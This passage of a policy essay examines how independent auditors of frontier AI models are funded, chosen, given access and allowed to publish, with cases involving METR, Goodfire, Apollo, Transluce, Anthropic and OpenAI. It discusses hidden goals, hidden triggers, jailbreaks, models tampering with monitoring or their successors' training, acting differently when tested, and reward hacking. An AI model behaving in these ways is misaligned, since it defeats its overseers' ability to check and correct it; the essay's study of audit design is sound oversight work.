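| A fee from the developer | Large sums quickly, and no need for a new law | Auditors who want the next contract, and developers who look for lenient ones |
| Free compute from the developer, no cash | No fee to lose, and enough computing power to study expensive models | The developer can still withdraw the compute, the access or the invitation |
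| Philanthropy | Freedom to choose the questions | A few donors, who may hold shares in AI companies or share one outlook |
| A compulsory levy on developers | Money that grows with the industry and doesn't depend on the result | It needs a law and a fund that the industry does not control |
| Government budgets | Public accountability, and possibly legal powers | Low salaries, budget cuts and political pressure |

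Anthropic is trying the first of these on a large scale. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will assess the alignment of Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). No charity in the field is likely to match that. But Anthropic is paying the firm that will judge it, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has some interest in AI looking safe enough to deploy. When Anthropic announced the deal, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

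METR, the nonprofit evaluator, takes no money from AI companies and describes itself as funded by donations, but it does use what it calls significant free tokens from them, meaning free use of their models. Auditors who study a developer's model need the developer's compute in some form, and METR mostly used the tokens for data analysis in its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But tokens are also the main thing these companies sell. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by SE Gyges, a critic of METR, values the free tokens at many millions of dollars. An evaluator that depends on them for its other research could lose them in a dispute with the companies.

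Donors can also have conflicts of interest. METR refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. AVERI, a think tank that promotes audits of the most advanced models, accepts money from some non-executive employees and former employees of these companies, but its co-founder Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of its funds. Neither rule covers donors who own shares in a developer. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, have the same gap and let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

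A levy removes the link between an auditor's fee and the audit's result. Since 2002, American public companies have had to pay such a levy to support the board that oversees their auditors, and those that refuse face legal action. Drug companies similarly pay fees towards the US regulator's review of their trials. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI developers pay into a common fund, and that an administrator select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither the developers nor the evaluators would have a role in governing the administrator.

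Without a law, a trust is the closest substitute. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before any contract ends early. This protects members from retaliation for a particular decision, but the board still needs Meta to add money when the trust runs low.

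Governments already pay for some evaluation. METR's supporters include the British government's AI Security Institute, and METR has a small contract with the European AI Office. But public employers struggle to compete with AI companies for staff, so Brundage favours an oversight body that could pay better than government and still fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

Who pays an auditor and who chooses it are separate problems, and one can be fixed without the other. Britain's financial regulator can appoint an outside reviewer for a firm and make the firm pay. Anthropic, by contrast, pays METR no fee but decides whether METR gets access. Gujarat's package changed both payment and selection at once, so we can't tell from it which matters more. For AI, selection may well matter more, because an evaluator can operate without one developer's fee but can't study a model that the developer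 won't give it access to.

### Assigning auditors and rating them

In 2026, Anthropic proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. The example of the strict and the lenient firm shows why doing both would help. Assigning the two firms at random would bring the chance that a cleared model has a problem back down from 6.6% to 4.5%, but the lenient firm would still do half the work. If a rating showed that the lenient firm was missing most problems and the assigning body stopped using it, the chance would fall to 2.3%.

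A useful rating of auditors has to come from cases where the right answer is known, including models with nothing wrong. A rating based on developers' satisfaction would reward leniency, and one based on the number of problems reported would reward false alarms. Auditors should also not be able to tell which cases are tests. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing this kind of blind testing from forensic laboratories, some of which slip test samples into routine work to see how well staff perform when they don't know they are being tested.

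Random assignment also works less well in a small market. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models and few firms are qualified to audit them, so even a lottery will soon send an auditor back to the same developer. A strict auditor no longer risks losing the contract, but may still want to keep friends at the developer or be hired by it later.

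Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with some of this. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company under evaluation or its direct competitors. As Bak-Coleman points out, the truthful answer can be "no" even for someone who left the company last month or is negotiating a job there. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "no" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's process disclosures mention the talks, but the standard did not require the evaluator to step aside.

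Scientific journals are stricter. *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Requiring AI evaluators to disclose such interests would burden them very little, but barring everyone who has them might exclude most of the people able to do the work. A sensible compromise would require auditors to disclose any interest from the past four years, and bar them from an audit if they own shares in the developer, have close family there or are discussing a job with it. AEF-1 already requires people to step aside if they or an immediate family member directly own shares. Brundage, whose staff helped to write the standard, calls it an early "bronze standard".

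### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Four days later, Gyges replied that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

Gyges's case draws partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that hosts some of those employees. Constellation says its workspace hosts over 200 people a week from dozens of AI safety organisations, in text reproduced on The Impact Job's *All Employers*. Participants in its programmes have gone on to safety jobs at METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Gyges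 argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted.

Gyges's argument about money is weaker. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient, by Gyges's own account, but received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. Even without such an understanding, METR's funding seems closer to Anthropic's investors than a refusal of company money suggests.

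The remaining objections are about Anthropic's power over METR. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its regulator. Gyges ranks this point last, but it seems to be his best because it would hold even if nobody at METR knew anyone at Anthropic.

METR has confirmed that its need for access affects its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR wrote that its reliance on good relationships with companies influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. It let companies leave without anyone being told and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible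 nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but its behaviour closely matches what Moore and colleagues would expect of honest people under pressure, except that METR noticed the influence and disclosed it.

Having evaluators work inside the company could make this worse. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends, which makes criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents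 are as useless to them as none. If he is right, auditors can't do the job without forming such friendships. Rotating the auditors would limit the friendships, and leaving the final judgement to colleagues who stay outside would limit their influence.

METR's defenders can answer that hardly anyone else has the skill, which is largely true. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers and the evaluators they contract. They warn that scrutiny may weaken when evaluators share a social network and a view of the risks with the developers' staff. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have also come under political attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put much of its money into AI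 safety. The scarcity of experts is a good reason to use METR, but it doesn't make METR more independent. A regulator with several competent firms to choose from would have less reason to accept these ties.

METR's record counts in its favour. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A firm anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to open with that. METR staff have also been modest about their role. Amodei made the comparison with bank supervisors, whereas METR staff wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

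None of this shows that METR's ties have changed any of its main conclusions, and METR's own admissions concern borderline matters. But the result of an interpretability audit often depends on borderline matters. A reader can reasonably give full weight to a problem that METR reports at Anthropic, since its ties would discourage it from reporting one, and somewhat less weight to a clean result. METR could make its clean results more credible by having an accounting firm publicly review its conflicts of interest, as Gyges suggests.

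### Goodfire and OpenAI

Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, has several conflicts of interest. In November 2026 OpenAI named it as one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought.

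The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, since few companies of its kind could expect a better price. But a client has already been willing to pay $5 billion for the company, and its founders and investors know this could happen again. An assessor in this position has a reason to stay on good terms with its clients even when it has no current offer.

Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that if Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the assessment. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The ties to the two companies would probably affect different judgements rather than cancel out. For example, Goodfire might be gentle about problems that OpenAI could fix quietly and harsher where OpenAI's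 methods compare badly with Anthropic's. American cardiology associations let an expert who has a relationship with a competitor join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that relationship affects.

The nature of the work may be a bigger problem than either tie. OpenAI says the work is mainly for monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs, and that its own researchers are the primary audience, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps to fix a model in training and then judges the result is partly judging its own work. For this reason, US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they evaluate. Goodfire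 also has a commercial interest in its platform appearing to work, so someone else should measure how often the platform misses things.

Goodfire's findings are therefore best used as engineering help that may also reveal problems. To support a public claim that a model has no hidden goal, OpenAI would need a different team, ideally one using other tools.

### Finding people who can do the work

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise that matches the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. For an interpretability audit, this means at least the following people, though one person may fill several roles:

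- An interpretability researcher who can train probes and autoencoders, steer a model, and recognise when a tool is giving nonsense.
- An engineer who can run a very large model while recording its activations, and who will notice if a script has silently skipped half the data.
- Someone who has trained such models and can tell from the training records which behaviour earned rewards.
- A statistician to choose the sample and the thresholds and to work out what a clean result rules out.
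- A specialist in the subject of the claim, such as computer security if the claim is about tampering with monitoring.
- An investigator who can interview staff and compare their answers with the records.
- A reviewer who took no part in the analysis and traces each conclusion in the report back to a result.

The shortage is worst among people who have trained frontier models or studied their activations, because until recently almost the only place to learn this work was at a developer. These are also the people developers most want to hire. Statisticians, investigators and reviewers are much easier to find, so whoever commissions an audit can recruit them from other fields, such as medicine or accounting, and give them the final say on ambiguous cases. The team would still need insiders to explain what a feature might mean, but those insiders would not decide whether the developer had passed.

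The existing evaluators are small. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years. Neither project is a full interpretability audit, and each concerns a single company. If every leading developer needed something similar for every major release, the existing evaluators could not keep up.

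Money can increase the supply of evaluators, though slowly. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment may train many new ones, but if they all train at one developer, they will bring its habits and their friendships with its staff to their later work. Universities could train people on open-weight models without anyone's permission, but those trainees would still have to learn how models many times larger differ from the ones they studied.

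According to Kalkar and colleagues, nobody can yet check a new evaluator's credentials because there are no criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. They propose testing evaluators' practical skills and approving them for particular kinds of work instead of giving them a general licence. Without these steps, a state register could not mean much. A firm that is good at finding dangerous capabilities from a model's answers may have no experience analysing its activations. Where no single firm has all the skills, they would let several work together as long as one remains responsible for the result. Until certification exists, whoever commissions an interpretability audit can give each candidate team a few test models, some with a planted problem and some without, and see what it reports.

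## Agreeing what auditors may see and publish

Even a good audit team can test only what the developer gives it access to. For example, the earlier claim was that a model tampers with its monitoring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 coding runs, even when auditors suppress its internal representation of being tested. Auditors who can only send prompts could count cases of tampering but couldn't suppress that representation, so half of the claim would go untested. If they had the weights but no company records, they could suppress it but would have to guess what tasks staff give the model. The developer and auditors therefore need to agree on access while they are wording the claim. They should agree on publication then too, because a developer that has already read an unwelcome finding will bargain harder over whether the auditors may publish it.

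### Levels of access

The usual vocabulary for auditors' access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). There, "outside-the-box" access means documents, data and help from staff, which an auditor can have with or without access to the model itself.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What an interpretability auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
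| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Whether a behaviour appears on the inputs tried |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to answering differently; sometimes, what a probe finds at one layer |
| De facto white-box | Run any computation on the model, including further training, without being able to copy the weights | Probes, autoencoders, circuit tracing and steering at any layer |
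| White-box | Also copy the weights | The same things, on the auditor's own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documentation and internal test results, and get technical help | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's own tests were sound |

De facto white-box access is enough for nearly all interpretability work. The auditor's code runs on the developer's machines, where it records activations, adds steering vectors and returns the results without the weights leaving those machines. Grey-box access can be less useful because the developer chooses which internal values to release. If an auditor gets activations from one layer and the model represents its goals in another, a probe may not find them.

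Casper and colleagues mainly argue that black-box testing can't cover the inputs that matter. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains one particular string of 12 lowercase letters. There are 26¹², or about 95 million billion, such strings, and an auditor testing a million a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Auditors therefore have to rely on inputs that seem relevant, which is an unreliable way to find hidden triggers like this one or jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). With white-box access, an auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would raise or lower the chance of a given output. The auditor can use them to choose which inputs to try next, but may still miss a well-hidden trigger.

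A black-box auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks every harmful reply, the auditor can't tell whether the model behind it has learned not to write them. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers. An auditor who can't retrain a model can't look for dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a little more training on harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

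When the paper was written, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, only black-box access and a few documents. Some evaluators can now also read a model's raw chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. This gives them more evidence, but it is still output, and a model can leave things out of it. A stronger objection is that the paper shows which tests white-box access makes possible, but not how many more problems auditors find by running them. Only trials on models with planted problems can settle that. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which does such audits and benefits from wider access.

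Their other conclusion, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that every audit report should state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Finding nothing with prompts rules out different things than finding nothing in the activations, and without this information a reader can't tell which result the auditors got.

### The developers' case for limits

Security is the developers' best reason for limiting auditors' access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the safeguards the company has built around it, and each outsider with access to the weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Outsiders may also leak details of unannounced products.

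Security is a good reason not to give auditors a copy of the weights, but not to refuse white-box access altogether. Casper and colleagues suggest a restricted programming interface, a secure room on the developer's premises, and legal safeguards like those already used in other audited industries. Security can even call for deeper access, because an auditor studying what a thief could do with stolen weights needs to be able to do the same things, including retraining the model.

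Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because an auditor who has learned how a company trains its models can't unlearn it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It had faced the same problem earlier, when it attributed a jump in the capability of its Mythos model to human research rather than help from AI. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the researchers. Anthropic said it could substantiate this evidence least in public, and gave further detail only to outside reviewers.

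Giving auditors access also takes staff time. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 involved about fifteen interviews. That is a light burden for a company with thousands of employees. Letting outsiders record activations from an unreleased model takes more work, since engineers have to build the connection and maintain it as the model changes, but the developer can reuse it for the next audit.

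While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. It may well be true of performance, since auditors can count wrong answers without access to the weights. It is much less plausible for verifying that a model has no hidden goal, because a model with a hidden goal may still give good answers.

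### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of both companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In the pledge that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Both companies also signed a White House accord that commits them to working with outside evaluators.

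Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team of six from METR had started work. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of its risk analysis. Anthropic can, however, require the team to redact certain sensitive material. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

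| Term | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge; the first large assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six people inside the company; the first assessment took the equivalent of two and a half | Apollo: six people. Transluce: staff whom OpenAI approves beforehand |
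| Models and records | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk team | Apollo: selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints and training data. METR: checkpoints and records from one training run. Transluce: a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| Model internals | The first assessment relied on benchmarks, company data and interviews | Goodfire analyses internals on its own platform; Transluce reads raw chains of thought |
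| Payment | None, but free tokens | Transluce: none, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information; METR may disclose that it did, and whether findings depended on it | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce may explain the effect on their conclusions |
| Quoting employees | Anything non-public from an interview is open to redaction | Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof |
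| Who sees the full findings | METR and Anthropic; the public gets the redacted text | Transluce: also a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Only Goodfire is assigned to do interpretability work, and it does that work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The teams that will publish conclusions about alignment seem to rely mainly on outputs, logs and documents. OpenAI could narrow this gap with little extra work by letting Apollo Research run probes on the checkpoints Apollo is already studying, or by having Goodfire test one stated claim and send the result to the board committee.

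METR's pilot covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which the model practises tasks and whatever earns a reward is strengthened. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. It can send prompts to checkpoints and collect the replies, and it can read records of the model's attempts at tasks. This gives METR black-box access at many points in training and a good deal of outside-the-box access. That should help with problems that appear during training and are hard to see by the end, but it won't show what the model represented internally and didn't say. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another test of the company's monitors, following a recent one.

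Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and another on its other three claims about subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes "meta-transparency", Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as an essential part of the deal.

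The rules on what employees say are stricter. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because an engineer's casual remark may be out of date or wrong, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. A remark that Apollo can't publish may still help its team decide which log to check, and a log can count as independent proof if Apollo has access to it.

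Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the most detailed public terms. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Its staff will see selected tests, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, and they may use some of their own tools. They can request more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal a decision to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

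The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. According to Apollo Research, some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model could, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. If Transluce found signs of this in an unreleased model, it would tell the committee, but it could not tell the public unless the same problem appeared in a released model.

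### Is this employee-level access?

Critics said immediately that OpenAI had promised more than this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which might well deter an employee who is worried about a model from talking to them.

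Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. He has inside knowledge but may also have a grievance, because OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees. Mowshowitz, who has neither, welcomed the pilots and the choice of evaluators but also concluded that the pilots don't meet the promise.

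OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most.

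The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. How much the difference matters depends on the audit. To test a fixed claim about one checkpoint, a team needs the checkpoint, a supply of realistic tasks and the relevant logs, and reading the developer's Slack would add little. But an auditor who gets only what is on an agreed list depends on the developer to know what should be on it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic mistakenly believed it had searched all the relevant transcripts for unauthorised access. Even an honest company cannot hand over a record it has forgotten about, but an outsider who can browse its systems and talk to its engineers has some chance of finding it.

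Broad access isn't enough either. Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as reported by EconoTimes. METR's access at Anthropic was closer to an employee's than any access at OpenAI, but it did not let METR both know what an employee knows and publish freely. METR's first large assessment there was heavily redacted.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

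Anthropic's Risk Reports explain why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed parts of two of them, with a different level of access each time.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed what the February report said about the risk from AI systems taking over research and development (automated R&D). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative. The error was probably minor. For example, if 20 employees answered and all said that a model couldn't replace a researcher, up to 13.9% of staff in general could still think otherwise, at the 95% confidence level. With only 19 answers, the limit would be 14.6%.

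METR's larger objections to the survey were that too few people took part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. METR published this review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can still see the original mistake.

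Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. It was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated R&D at "low", but was less confident in it because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models. It also disclosed a gap in one of its safety classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

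On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the part of the report closest to an interpretability auditor's concerns. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an agreement that predated METR's wider access. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and details of method but none of its conclusions.

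Reviewers who see only a document can judge its logic. This section of the Risk Report bases its argument on eight claims, one of which rests partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment. A careful reader could notice if the assessment was too weak to support that claim, but couldn't tell if a script had skipped a batch of transcripts or an analyst had mislabelled a feature. Anthropic also had Claude review its risk assessment, which may catch errors of reasoning but is hardly independent.

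METR had far more material for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

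The disagreement was about how Anthropic had described its estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. In the public report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

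The public sentence accurately reported the best estimate, but a reader would take "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was confident of being below the line, when it had privately called the opposite plausible. Someone shortening a long passage for publication could easily drop the qualification without meaning to mislead. Only a reader with both versions could have noticed the omission.

### What METR measured and what Anthropic removed

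METR published its own assessment of the acceleration on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny, the assessment drew on interviews and on internal data about benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty is log-normal, as is usual for a ratio, there is a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

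The estimate also depended on how METR did the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on an overall figure of about 2 for well-specified tasks and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

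METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. People who agree on these figures could still disagree about whether AI has sped up research "by a factor of 2", depending on whether they count all of the acceleration or only AI's share. Auditors of a model's internals will have the same problem with words such as "aware" or "deceptive" unless the parties define them beforehand.

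Anthropic let METR publish these numbers but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's assessment, the company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

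Anthropic's reason is respectable. If faster progress is dangerous, so is publishing how to achieve it. But a company would also want to withhold this information for commercial reasons, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart. The missing information matters most where METR reports finding nothing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as a central conclusion that there are no observed bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. To judge a claim like that, a reader needs to know where METR looked and how likely it was to notice a bottleneck.

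### Catching an honest developer's errors

METR found the miscounted survey answer because it checked the results as well as the summary, and it found the overconfident "not yet" because it had the private text and the figures behind it. In both cases, a reviewer with only the public report would have had nothing to compare it with. People also often find their own mistakes while preparing their work for outside reviewers. Anthropic's staff noticed the gap in its transcript search while assembling material for METR.

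These examples show that reviewers with access to the underlying material can catch real mistakes, though nobody knows how many METR missed. In both of its R&D reviews, METR still agreed with Anthropic about the level of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's judgements may have been sound and only the supporting analysis careless. But a reviewer who depends on the company for its evidence will also find it easier to correct a count or a phrase than to overturn a conclusion.

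The lesson from METR's three reviews and its assessment of the acceleration applies fairly directly to interpretability audits, though none of them was one. In the white-box part of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic described ten patterns without saying how often each occurred. An outside reviewer of that work would need the score for each transcript, the decoded text, the activations it came from, and the internal draft with any qualifications it contained. The reviewer could then recount the cases, decode a sample again, and compare each sentence of the summary with the draft, which would probably catch more in a day than reading the finished card would in a week.

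### How a report can state its limits

A redacted audit report can still be useful if the auditors explain how the redactions affected it. The simplest way to do this is with a statement at the top. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Its November assessment of Anthropic opens with nearly the opposite statement. Readers who saw only the conclusions of the two reports would not know that the published evidence supports the first report's much better than the second's.

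A list of what the developer removed is better still. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, answered a reader's question by listing the redactions: details and wording from a checklist of assurances OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

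Auditors should also say whether the redacted evidence made them more or less concerned. Suppose they have six pieces of evidence about a hidden goal, and the developer redacts four because they reveal how it trains its models. If the four were worrying and the remaining two are reassuring, readers will get the wrong impression even though every published sentence is true. Auditors can correct that impression without revealing training methods by writing, "The redacted evidence made us more concerned than the published evidence alone would have."

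The report should also mark each conclusion that depends on material readers can't see. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers tried to do this wherever non-public evidence had influenced them, but they did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. An agreement could assign someone with no stake in the audit to compare the full and redacted versions and check that each redaction was made for a reason the contract allows.

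Transluce will publish what access it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Developers have a reason to refuse fewer requests if they know their refusals will be made public. A record of requests covers only what the auditors knew to ask for, so it is most useful when they also have the right to look around.

For the claim about tampering with monitoring, a statement of limits might look like this:

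| Conclusion | Evidence and its status | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmed tampering in 5,000 runs | Counts published; task descriptions redacted | The arithmetic, but not whether the tasks were realistic |
| Suppressing the representation of being tested made no important difference | Results published; layer and steering strength redacted | The size of the effect, but not whether the suppression worked |
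| Staff have seen no tampering in daily use | Interviews; the developer declined to attest to them | Nothing, so the auditors give this no weight |
| Whether earlier checkpoints tampered | Request for the checkpoints refused | Nothing; the question is open |

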